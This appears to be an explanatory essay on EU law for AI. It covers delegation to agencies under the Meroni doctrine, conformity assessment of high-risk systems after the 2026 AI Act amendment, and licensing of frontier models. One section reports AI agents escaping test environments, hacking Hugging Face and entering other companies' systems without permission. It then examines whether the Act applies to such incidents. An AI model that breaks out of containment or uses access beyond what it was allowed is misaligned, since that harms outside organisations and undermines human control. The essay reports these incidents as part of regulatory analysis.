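In 2012, after the financial crisis, EU lawmakers gave the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) an emergency power to restrict short selling. A short seller sells shares it does not own, hoping to profit if their price falls. The United Kingdom objected that the power gave ESMA wide political discretion, contrary to *Meroni*.

Niilo Jääskinen, the Advocate General who advised the Court on the case, recommended annulling the power, though for a different reason. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Council & Parliament* (2013) summarises his view that the power went beyond harmonising national laws for the internal market.

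The Court of Justice of the EU upheld ESMA's power in January 2014. Its press release, *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014), lists the limits that persuaded it. ESMA could act only against a cross-border threat to financial markets or stability, and only if national authorities had done nothing or too little. It had to consult other bodies, consider the effect on markets and review each measure at least every three months. The Court concluded that lawmakers had defined the power precisely and that judges could review its use.

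This loosened the doctrine considerably. ESMA still had to judge how serious a threat was and how to respond, and its measures could bind a whole market. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to 'agencification' in the EU* (2014) points out that the treaties now expressly allow the EU courts to review what agencies do, which addresses much of the concern behind the older cases. The Court also held that Article 114 can be the legal basis for individual measures about a particular product, which matters for any licensing agency because a licence is an individual decision.

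### Is the doctrine still alive?

Two recent cases about failing banks show that the Court still limits what an agency may decide. In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, arranged the sale of Banco Popular, Spain's sixth-largest banking group, to Santander for one euro. The Commission approved the plan less than an hour later. Shareholders and creditors, who had lost their money, argued that the agency had taken the real decision.

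In 2024 the Court of Justice of the EU found the arrangement for rescuing banks lawful because the Commission, or sometimes the Council, takes responsibility for the final judgement. Rescuing a bank involves weighing financial stability, public money and the interests of shareholders and creditors. The Court held that the EU's institutions must make such choices, and that investors must therefore sue the Commission rather than the agency.

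The second case concerned the Latvian bank ABLV. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Sentenza della Corte (Grande Sezione)* (2025) confirmed that the Single Resolution Board could decide on its own not to rescue a bank. The Board welcomed the ruling because it can now refuse without anyone's endorsement. The ruling does not necessarily mean that every agency needs the Commission only for approvals, because refusals have different effects. If the Board declines to rescue a bank, national authorities deal with the failure under national law, whereas a company cannot sell a product that a licensing agency has refused.

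Scholars disagree about how much of the *Meroni* doctrine still applies. Simoncini (2025), in *Eroding Meroni*, argues that practice and case law have weakened it, and that it was probably never suited to agencies. She thinks the Court wrongly separates technical from political decisions, since complex technical assessments may also require value judgements. She would let agencies exercise discretion once lawmakers have made the main policy choices. Some earlier scholars went further and denied that *Meroni*, a ruling about private bodies, applied directly to EU agencies. Patrin, by contrast, considers the doctrine "still very much alive", and points to the powers that lawmakers have given agencies in banking.

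The *Meroni* doctrine still affects how officials write laws. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving direct supervision of major trading platforms and all crypto-asset service providers to ESMA, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission presents a wide-ranging legislative package*. In May 2026 the Council's lawyers advised that some of the new powers needed tighter limits, as Roux reported in *Some of ESMA's empowerments need further framing, legal service says* (2026). They thought adjustments could make the transfer lawful. *Meroni* now mainly requires lawmakers to settle the policy questions before giving an agency power, rather than barring powerful agencies.

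### Why EMA advises and EASA decides

The usual explanation for why the Commission signs medicine authorisations is that weighing a drug's benefits against its risks takes more discretion than an agency may hold. EASA and the European Union Agency for Railways can issue decisions themselves because they check products against existing requirements. Under the food law behind the smoke flavourings case, as with medicines, independent scientists assess the risk and the Commission decides what to do about it.

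This explains only part of the difference. EASA uses a lot of judgement when it writes special conditions for an unusual aircraft. Its standing certification specifications are not legally binding, which keeps it formally within the doctrine. But Simoncini cites the legal scholar Paul Craig's observation that the industry treats them as if they were binding. EMA's committee applies a test that lawmakers wrote and courts can review. After the short-selling judgment, lawmakers could probably let EMA authorise at least some medicines itself, starting with generics.

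They also have a political reason to keep authorisation with the Commission. Before the Commission authorises a medicine, it submits its draft decision to a committee of national governments. If EMA issued the authorisation, governments would lose that say unless lawmakers gave them another. Unlike the High Authority in *Meroni*, the Commission can replace the experts' conclusion with its own. It must explain any departure from EMA's opinion, and its decision can be challenged in court.

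### How a company challenges a refusal

Who makes the decision also determines where a company can challenge it. The last row of this table is hypothetical because no EU body currently has to approve an AI model before release.

| Product | Who decides | First challenge | Next challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Medicine** | The Commission, on EMA's opinion | Re-examination by EMA's committee, before the Commission decides | General Court |
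| **Aircraft design** | EASA | EASA's Board of Appeal | General Court |
| **Train for several countries** | The European Union Agency for Railways | The agency's Board of Appeal | General Court |
| **AI model, if the AI Office approved it** | The Commission | None, unless lawmakers created one | General Court |

A drug company cannot sue over EMA's opinion, because only the Commission's decision has legal effect, but it can challenge that decision by showing that the opinion behind it was flawed. The General Court, the EU's lower court, checks whether the authority followed the procedure, got the facts right, gave adequate reasons and avoided obvious errors. It does not repeat the scientific assessment. The company in the Hopveus case won because of how EMA had chosen its experts, and the judges did not have to decide whether the drug worked.

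An aircraft maker must go to EASA's Board of Appeal before it can sue the agency. The EU's railway agency has a similar board, which also hears complaints that the agency has missed a deadline. Board members must be independent of their agency and can examine technical questions more closely than a court would. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that the appeal board of the EU's energy agency could not limit itself to looking for obvious errors.

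A company that appeals a refusal to an agency's board of appeal still cannot sell its product while it waits. An appeal against an EASA decision does not normally suspend that decision, and suspending a refusal would not give the company permission to sell.

### Approval by the AI Office

The Commission set up the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024, inside its department for digital policy. The office is not a separate legal body, and the powers it uses belong to the Commission. If lawmakers required the office's approval before a company could release a frontier model, they would be giving that power to the Commission, which the treaties created, so the Meroni doctrine would hardly matter. Lawmakers would still have to write the essential elements of the approval test into the law, as they did for smoke flavourings.

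Although this solution is legally simple, it makes decisions less independent. The treaties require commissioners to be independent of national governments, but the Commission also promotes Europe's AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States, where many of the leading developers are based. An official who wanted to refuse an American model, or a promising European one, would have colleagues with good reasons to want it approved.

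The Commission has political interests in medicines too, but EMA's scientists work outside it and publish their conclusions, so anyone can see when the Commission overrules them. If AI Office staff recommended a refusal and their superiors disagreed, the public might never find out. Lawmakers could fix much of this problem by having independent experts publish an opinion before the Commission decides.

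There is also an argument for leaving the decision with politicians, because blocking a model that many people want could have large economic and security consequences, and the European Parliament can dismiss the Commission but not the head of an agency. The argument is stronger for decisions about how much risk society should accept than for decisions about whether a model passed a test.

### A separate AI agency

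A separate agency would need a more precise legal test than the AI Office would. If the law required it to refuse any model that was not in the public interest, the agency would have to weigh safety against economic growth, research and military strength. That is close to what the Court of Justice of the EU described in 2024 as broad discretion over the fundamental issues of a policy area. The law would be legally safer if it named the dangers, such as substantial help with making biological weapons, and specified the tests, the results that require a refusal and the safeguards that could change the decision.

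Researchers would have to agree on tests and thresholds good enough to put into such a law. If they could not, lawmakers could let the agency assess the model and leave the final decision to the Commission, as they do with medicines. The legal case for dividing the roles this way is stronger the less settled the science is.

Article 114 would probably support a licence to release a model. The European Parliament and Council used it for the July 2026 changes to the AI Act, and different national licences would obstruct trade. A licence to train a model, or to use it only inside the company that built it, would be harder to justify because the developer might not be selling anything yet. Lawmakers would have to show that national rules on training were distorting the internal market or were likely to. Otherwise they might need the treaty article that requires unanimity, which would let a single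 government block the law.

The agency would also need an appeal board with enough technical knowledge to question its findings and a short deadline for ruling. The courts alone would be too slow, because a model would be obsolete by the time its developer won the right to release it. ABLV challenged decisions from February 2018, lost in the General Court in July 2022 and lost its final appeal in December 2025, almost eight years after the decisions.

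## High-risk AI systems: who checks them before sale

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it serves a use listed in an annex to the Act, such as biometrics, education, recruitment, credit scoring, policing or migration. It also treats a system as high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, for which EU law already requires an outside assessment. In both cases the developer must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and achieve adequate accuracy. For most listed uses, nobody outside the company has to check that the system meets these requirements before it is sold.

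### The routes in Article 43

The table follows the European Commission's *Article 43*, from its online guide to the Act.

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| **Most listed uses, such as recruitment and education** | The developer alone |
| **Biometrics, with harmonised standards fully applied** | The developer alone, or a notified body if the developer prefers |
| **Biometrics, with standards missing or only partly applied** | A notified body |
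| **The same, for police, migration or asylum authorities or EU institutions** | A market surveillance authority, acting as the notified body |
| **AI in products such as medical devices and lifts** | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, who must also cover the AI requirements |

The Act calls the first route internal control. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the developer verifies its own quality management system and examines its own technical documentation against the legal requirements. It also checks that its development process and plans for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. Then it signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, much as the maker of the pillar drill does. Unlike the drill's maker, it must usually register its product in an EU database first, so the authorities know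 the system exists.

Under internal control, a company that sells recruitment software may assess its own system even if no standard exists. The rules for dangerous machines and biometric systems are stricter in this respect, because a missing standard can make a notified body compulsory.

Public authorities also have a narrow role. A market surveillance authority replaces the notified body only where the developer needs or chooses an outside assessment. A company that sells face recognition to the police may therefore assess the system itself if it fully applies the harmonised standards.

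A substantial modification requires a new assessment. But if a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the developer planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. This avoids a new assessment after every update, but it relies on the developer to predict how the system will change.

*Recital 125*, in the Act's preamble, explains why lawmakers preferred self-assessment. Professional certifiers had experience of product safety, but the listed uses posed different risks, so lawmakers considered it appropriate to limit outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". This reasoning concerns certifiers' lack of expertise and does not show that developers can judge their own systems fairly. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to other listed uses, taking into account how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

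### What the 2026 amendment changed

None of these assessments is compulsory yet. The July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for listed uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records that the amendment passed by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

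The Commission had wanted the rules to start applying once standards and other tools were ready, up to a maximum delay. Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the rules may take effect before the standards are ready.

The delay also exempts more systems. If a company lawfully sells at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A recruitment tool that reaches the market in November 2027 could stay on sale for years without a conformity assessment, though frequent updates would make this hard for most software.

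The European Parliament and Council also removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers will then have one law to follow. The machinery list still determines which machines a notified body must check.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to sector rules too, but in May 2026 negotiators decided to keep them fully under the AI Act, as Gleiss Lutz's *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR* explains. As a compromise, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where product laws already give people as much protection as particular AI Act requirements, so that those requirements can be limited.

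Keeping medical devices under the AI Act matters less if fewer of them count as high-risk. AI in a product is high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment. The Commission's proposed revision of the Medical Device Regulation would place medical software in class I by default, with higher classes for listed situations. An AI tool that dropped from class IIa to class I would usually no longer need an outside assessment and would therefore lose its high-risk status under the AI Act. The law firm Gleiss Lutz doubts that many tools would drop to class I, because the proposed wording could still put software in class IIa even when it is used in "non-serious situations".

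One such gap already exists for custom-made medical devices. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, point out that the maker of a custom-made device does not need a notified body unless the device is a class III implant. Custom-made software that guides life-or-death treatment can therefore be in the highest device class and still fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. The four researchers work for Germany's accreditation body, which assesses certifiers and so has an interest in outside assessment, but the gap follows from the text of the AI Act and the EU's medical device law.

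Lawmakers did fix another problem they identified. Under the original Act, a notified body could examine an AI product without checking how the company managed it over time, because some product procedures do not cover that. Such a check can miss a system that becomes more biased as it learns from its users. Under the Commission's proposed amendment, some procedures would have let a notified body audit the company without assessing the AI system itself. The final text requires both checks, along with continued surveillance of the company's quality system.

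For now, notified bodies that already work under product laws may assess AI in those products if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by late January 2028.

### The AI Office's new premarket role

The amendment also gave the AI Office a task that resembles licensing. Under the new Article 75(1e), the office is responsible for assessing some high-risk systems before sale and verifying that they may go on the market. However, the Commission must have notified bodies carry out the tests and assessments on its behalf.

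The task covers only systems that the AI Office supervises and that already need an outside assessment. The office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group. It does not supervise AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure or the courts, or certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. Among the remaining uses, only biometrics can require an outside assessment, and only if standards are missing or the developer has not fully applied them.

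Suppose a company uses its own general-purpose model to build a tool that estimates callers' emotions from their voices. While no harmonised standard exists, the tool needs an outside assessment, and the AI Office is responsible for it. A start-up that builds the same tool on that company's model would go to a notified body of its choice. If the first company instead builds a tool that ranks job applicants, the AI Office supervises the tool, but the company assesses it itself. Once suitable standards exist for the emotion tool, the company can assess that tool itself too, provided it applies them in full. The new AI Office procedure may therefore handle very few systems.

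The AI Office also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. Lawmakers did not exclude regulated products from this supervision. If a search engine included a symptom checker that counted as a medical device and needed certification by a notified body, the AI Office would apparently be responsible for the AI assessment. The amendment does not specify how that assessment would fit with the device's certification.

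Few companies may use the procedure, but it changes the relationship between developer and assessor. The developer applies to the Commission, which entrusts the assessment to a notified body and can withdraw it immediately if the body performs badly. The developer still pays the body directly. If the Commission also selects the body, as the wording suggests, notified bodies would not compete for clients as they do for medical devices, and the Commission would not need its own testers.

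### One function in three settings

Many AI systems sort a long list to show a person what to look at first. One might rank job applicants for a recruiter, another might put brain scans with signs of bleeding at the top of a radiologist's queue, and a third might show pilots which nearby aircraft needs their attention. All three can fail by ranking something important so low that the person looks at it too late or never.

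| | Job applicants | Brain scans | Nearby aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who examines the system** | The developer | A notified body | EASA, which checks part of the company's evidence |
| **Whose approval it needs** | Nobody's | The notified body's | EASA's |
| **When the AI rules apply** | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 | When the EU adds them to aviation law |
| **How a mistake comes to light** | An applicant may never learn of it | A radiologist may find the bleeding later | Pilots may see the aircraft or report a near miss |

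The developer of the recruitment tool follows internal control. It might test whether the tool ranks equally qualified men and women differently, and correct any difference it finds. But the developer decides how thorough that test is, and no outsider has to see the results before an employer uses the tool. Jacobs and colleagues add that internal control, unlike the notified body procedure for biometrics, includes no continuing outside surveillance of the developer's quality system.

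Under the current MDR, the scan software would be at least class IIa, so its maker would need a notified body to examine the clinical evidence, compliance with the AI requirements and the company's quality system. The device expert panels would not review it because they deal with implants and devices that deliver or remove medicines.

The aircraft function would probably count as novel and complex, and an error could affect the alerts that pilots rely on. Even a company with a top record would then fall into EASA's risk class 3 of 4, so EASA would take part in some of the tests.

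The AI Act's detailed requirements do not apply directly to aircraft, but the Commission must take them into account when it writes aviation rules. EASA is preparing the technical detail. It published its first proposal on 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* reports that the proposal covers human factors, ethics and evidence that an AI system works as intended, both for AI that assists people and for AI that works with them as part of a team. The proposed requirements do not depend on a particular AI technology and cover safety throughout a system's life (Halldale, *Navigating the Runway*).

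These specifications are general, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit them into the rules for each part of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. The rules EASA intends to amend include those on aircrew, aerodromes and air traffic equipment. EASA was still working towards these more specific requirements in September 2026, according to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Until the requirements are ready, EASA can write special conditions for an individual design.

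An aircraft system can contribute to hundreds of deaths, which is a good reason to examine it more closely than recruitment software. But mistakes by recruitment software are the hardest to notice, and the law requires the least outside checking of it.

### Should high-risk uses need a licence?

In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2024), the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale propose treating a high-risk system as unlawful until its developer has justified it. The developer would have to show that the system is not discriminatory, manipulative, unfair or inaccurate, and that its purpose and legal basis are legitimate. The American lawyer Andrew Tutt had already proposed an agency to regulate algorithms in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), but he would have required its approval for only some of them.

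Recruitment is the best example in support of their argument. An air navigation service provider that buys a faulty radio has a strong reason to find the fault, but an employer that buys a biased ranking tool may be satisfied with the people the employer hires. The rejected applicants did not choose the tool, cannot test it and rarely know how it ranked other people. They are therefore unlikely to sue, and the harm can last for years. The Act's definition of a serious incident, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, but a developer can report only the breaches that somebody has noticed.

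Nobody has a reliable count of high-risk AI systems, though the usual argument against licensing them is that there are too many. When the German initiative appliedAI classified 106 business AI systems in 2023, it considered 18% high-risk and could not decide about another 40%. If 5,000 systems a year each needed 20 days of an expert's time, the EU would need about 450 full-time assessors, which is a lot but not impossible. It would need many more if developers made substantial modifications several times a year.

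The fee might be modest. In 2021 the Commission estimated that verifying a high-risk system would cost its supplier €3,000 to €7,500, or about 2–4% of the €170,000 it assumed for an average system. The Commission made this forecast before anyone had carried out such an assessment. Delay could cost far more. If a licence took as long as a device certificate now does, a recruitment tool could be out of date before it went on sale.

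The shortage of assessors is the strongest objection for now. Notified bodies took an average of 1,041 days to be designated under the MDR. At that pace, a certifier that applied for designation under the AI Act when the amendment took effect in July 2026 would qualify in June 2029, well after both new deadlines. Certifiers that already work in other sectors should be quicker, because they can reuse their documents. A new licensing authority would have to compete with them and with AI companies for experts.

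But the current rules also help keep assessors scarce. A certifier has little reason to hire specialists in workplace discrimination if no recruitment developer needs its certificate. Waiting for enough assessors before requiring any outside assessment could prolong the "initial phase" indefinitely.

A certificate can state that a hiring tool met specified limits on specified data, but it cannot guarantee that every employer will use the tool fairly. Measures of fairness can also conflict. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and 50 in the first group and 20 in the second are suitable. A tool recommends 80% of the suitable applicants and 20% of the unsuitable ones in both groups, so its error rates are equal. Yet 80% of the people it recommends from the first group are suitable, compared with 50% from the second. Researchers proved in 2016 that, when groups differ like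 this, a tool that makes mistakes cannot equalise all of these rates at once. An assessor can measure the rates, but lawmakers and courts should decide which matters most. New York City, for example, has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023 but sets no score that a tool must reach. Employers also affect the outcome through the jobs they advertise and how closely they follow the tool's ranking.

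A licence would face the same difficulty, so a public authority would need a clearer test to do much better than a notified body. As a cautious first step, the Commission could use its existing power to require outside assessment for recruitment and other uses where the people harmed are unlikely to notice. The AI Office's new procedure would then apply automatically to tools that developers build on their own general-purpose models, and the Commission would entrust the assessment to a notified body. Before that, market surveillance authorities could examine a random sample of self-assessed systems from the EU database. This would provide the first independent evidence of how well internal control works, though under the rules they will have little to examine until December 2027.

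## Frontier models: what EU law requires before release

Many AI tools, including some that rank job applicants, run on general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. The AI Act regulates these models separately from the tools. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce the risks themselves and report to the Commission, which can intervene if it finds their work inadequate. A general-purpose model doesn't need a CE mark, a declaration of conformity or an examination by a notified body, and no authority has to approve it before release.

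### Which models the strictest rules cover

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. These are models whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and whose failures could spread through the many products built on them. In its announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the European Commission lists the main dangers as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

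Capability is hard to measure, so the Act uses the amount of computation in training as a rough substitute. It presumes that a model belongs in the category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Engineers often estimate the total like this:

**operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

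A developer above the threshold can contest this presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because of its test results or number of users. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. This power matters because developers keep getting more capability out of the same amount of computation.

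### From notification to release

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so they often know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. The notification is not an application for approval, and the developer does not have to wait for an answer.

The Act also requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also protect the model and its computers against intruders and report serious incidents. These duties are broad, and the Act doesn't specify which tests to run or which results would make a model too dangerous to release.

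Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with the AI Office's support and the Commission published in July 2025. Tech Policy Press names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Companies that do not sign must still meet the Act's duties and show the Commission how they do so. Signing gives less legal protection than following a harmonised standard, because the Code creates no presumption of conformity.

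The Code turns the Act's duties into a sequence with deadlines:

| Step | When a signatory must take it |
|---|---|
| **Adopt a safety framework** | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release |
| **Send the framework to the AI Office** | Within five business days of adopting it |
| **Send a model report to the AI Office** | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith and it sends an interim report at once |
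| **Report a serious incident** | Within 2 to 15 days of learning that the model was involved, depending on the harm |

The framework covers the company's models in general. It sets out which levels of risk the company would accept, which safeguards it would add as models become more dangerous, and who is responsible. For example, it might require stronger protection against theft and misuse for a model able to help a novice make a biological weapon. The model report applies the framework to a particular model. It describes the tests, results and safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. Signatories generally also need independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they cannot find anyone qualified.

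The developer therefore sets the limit, measures the model against it and decides whether to go ahead. EMA assesses a medicine before anyone can sell it, whereas the AI Office may receive the full model report three weeks after the public starts using the model. The report still has some value as a check because it commits the company to specific reasons for thinking the model safe, which the AI Office can compare with what happens later.

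### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It had sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it, according to The Next Web. The Commission can now demand documents and information from a developer. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or have independent experts evaluate it. It can then require the developer to comply with the rules or reduce a serious risk, and can restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

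Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The percentage sets the limit for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. Refusing to supply information or blocking an evaluation can bring a fine even if the model complies.

A separate regulation, in force since 10 August, sets out how developers must give access to a model and how the Commission runs proceedings that could end in a fine. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* notes that the regulation also covers companies' access to the file and their right to comment on preliminary findings. These rights make the process fairer but slower, and a new model may replace the one under investigation before the Commission reaches a decision.

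The Commission's oversight of frontier models resembles market surveillance more than authorisation, because a model stays available unless the Commission acts. But the Commission should know much more about a frontier model than a national authority knows about a drill, because developers must notify it of each model above the threshold and signatories of the Code send it their safety reports without being asked.

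The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their additional duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked about cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

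### Models that escaped from tests

The first serious test of these powers came from models that caused trouble before release or independently of it. In summer 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that can carry out computer tasks by itself, escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations without permission (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In September Google said that one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The model had found information online and guessed login details that it treated as part of the exercise (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

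JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told EU officials about their incidents. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with both companies, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office found the documents they volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests. It is unclear whether these requests belonged to the August round, because The Next Web dates them to October. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

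The European Commission also called a special meeting of the Scientific Panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The experts warned that leading companies were building more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

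Even the duty to report such incidents has gaps. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that companies may not have to report future incidents. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An agent could break into a company's systems, look around and leave without clearly causing any of these. The Code is stricter but voluntary. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

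### Does the Act apply to testing?

The Act exempts research and testing before release, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the Act covers models that escape. The relevant provisions support different answers. Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act reproduces the three that most help the companies.

| Provision | Content | Whom it helps |
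|---|---|---|
| **Article 2(8)** | The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before release, except testing in real-world conditions | Mainly the companies |
| **Article 3(9) and (10)** | Release means first supplying a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity | The companies |
| **Article 3(63)** | The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release | The companies |
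| **Article 52** | Developers must notify the Commission once they know a model will cross the threshold, which may be before release | The Commission |
| **Article 55** | Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, release or use | The Commission |
| **Recital 115** | Developers should report a serious incident that a model's development or use causes | The Commission |

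Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it was a stretch to say that a developer had put an escaped agent into service. The Commission's position is harder to defend because its own guidance, *Scope and objectives*, states that the Act does not apply to research, development and prototyping before release. Recital 25, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, likewise excludes "product-oriented research, testing and development activity" before release.

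A Commission official, speaking anonymously, told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing. The official argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is a good reason to have a rule, but the argument fits the wording of the Act poorly, because release requires somebody to supply the model commercially and nobody does so when a model escapes.

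The exception for testing in real-world conditions does not clearly help the Commission either. The Act defines such testing as testing an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. A company that believes its agent is confined to a simulation is not deliberately running such a test. The exception would fit better if the company had knowingly given the agent access to the live internet.

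People familiar with the planned investigations described a more promising argument to Bloomberg: the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 expressly covers risks from development, and the word "development" would have little effect if a company's conduct before release could never count. One way to reconcile the provisions is to apply the duties only once a company releases a model, but let the Commission examine how the company managed risks while developing it. The Commission could then investigate a failed test of a model that later went on sale in the EU, but could do nothing about a model the company never released there.

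Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts testing only before release, so a company that tests a model already on sale in the EU cannot rely on the exemption, even if the test is unrelated to any customer. Some internal use may also fall under the Act, because supplying an AI system for one's own use in the EU counts as putting it into service. But that rule covers systems, not models, and would not apply to a developer that uses its system only in California. No court has yet ruled on these questions.

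### Permission for the experiment itself

Clinical trials and prototype flights need permission in advance, but the AI Act requires none for testing a frontier model, however capable it is. If the exemption covers the 2026 incidents, the Commission has no powers over a model until the company releases it in the EU, even if it has already harmed people outside the company.

EU law on genetically modified microorganisms is a closer parallel to AI testing than the rules for medicines or aircraft, because most AI tests are not supposed to expose outsiders to anything. A drug company doesn't need a trial authorisation to study a substance in a test tube, but a laboratory needs an authority's consent before working with the more dangerous classes of these microorganisms, even though it intends to keep them inside the building.

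## Would a licence suit frontier models?

A licence could close the gap the AI Act leaves before release, but only if it applies to the right step. Lawmakers could require permission to develop frontier models at all, to train a particular model, to use it internally, or to release it.

| What needs a licence | What the authority could stop | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer** | A company with weak security or a poor safety record | A dangerous model from a company with a good record |
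| **A training run** | Training by a company that could not protect the finished model from thieves | Dangers that nobody predicted, and improvements after training |
| **Internal use** | Tests and research that give a model too much access to other computers | Theft of the model, and uses the company does not report |
| **Release** | A model that gives the public dangerous help | Theft, or an escape during testing |

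A licence for internal use, unlike one for release, might have covered the test in which an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, because the authority could have asked beforehand how OpenAI would confine the agent. But internal use is the hardest of the four to police, because developers use new models for their own programming and research every day and nobody outside the company sees when that starts.

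### The main proposals

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek et al., 2023) treated licensing as a later step. Its 24 authors, some of whom worked for AI companies, wanted governments to begin with safety standards and reporting duties. They thought licences were justified only for the riskiest activities, and only if evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation seemed inadequate. In their view, licensing the models of 2023 might have burdened developers too much for the risks involved. If licences became necessary, they thought a licence for release would be closest to the practice in other dangerous industries, but it might not be enough because somebody could steal or leak a model before its release.

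The first of their two conditions is easier to meet now that models have broken into real companies' systems. The second is harder to judge because the European Commission has had enforcement powers over frontier models for only four months.

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) sets out the most detailed scheme, based on the American procedure for certifying aircraft. A company that plans to train a model above a large computing threshold would first apply for a training authorisation. It would describe the model, give a timetable, estimate how the model's abilities will develop and let the authority verify its security. While monitoring the training, the authority would write a certification basis, which is the set of requirements for that particular model. The company would plan an experiment to show that the model meets each requirement. After training, the company would run the experiments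 and the authority would check the results. A successful model would receive a "deployment card" stating how the company may release it and which safeguards must stay in place.

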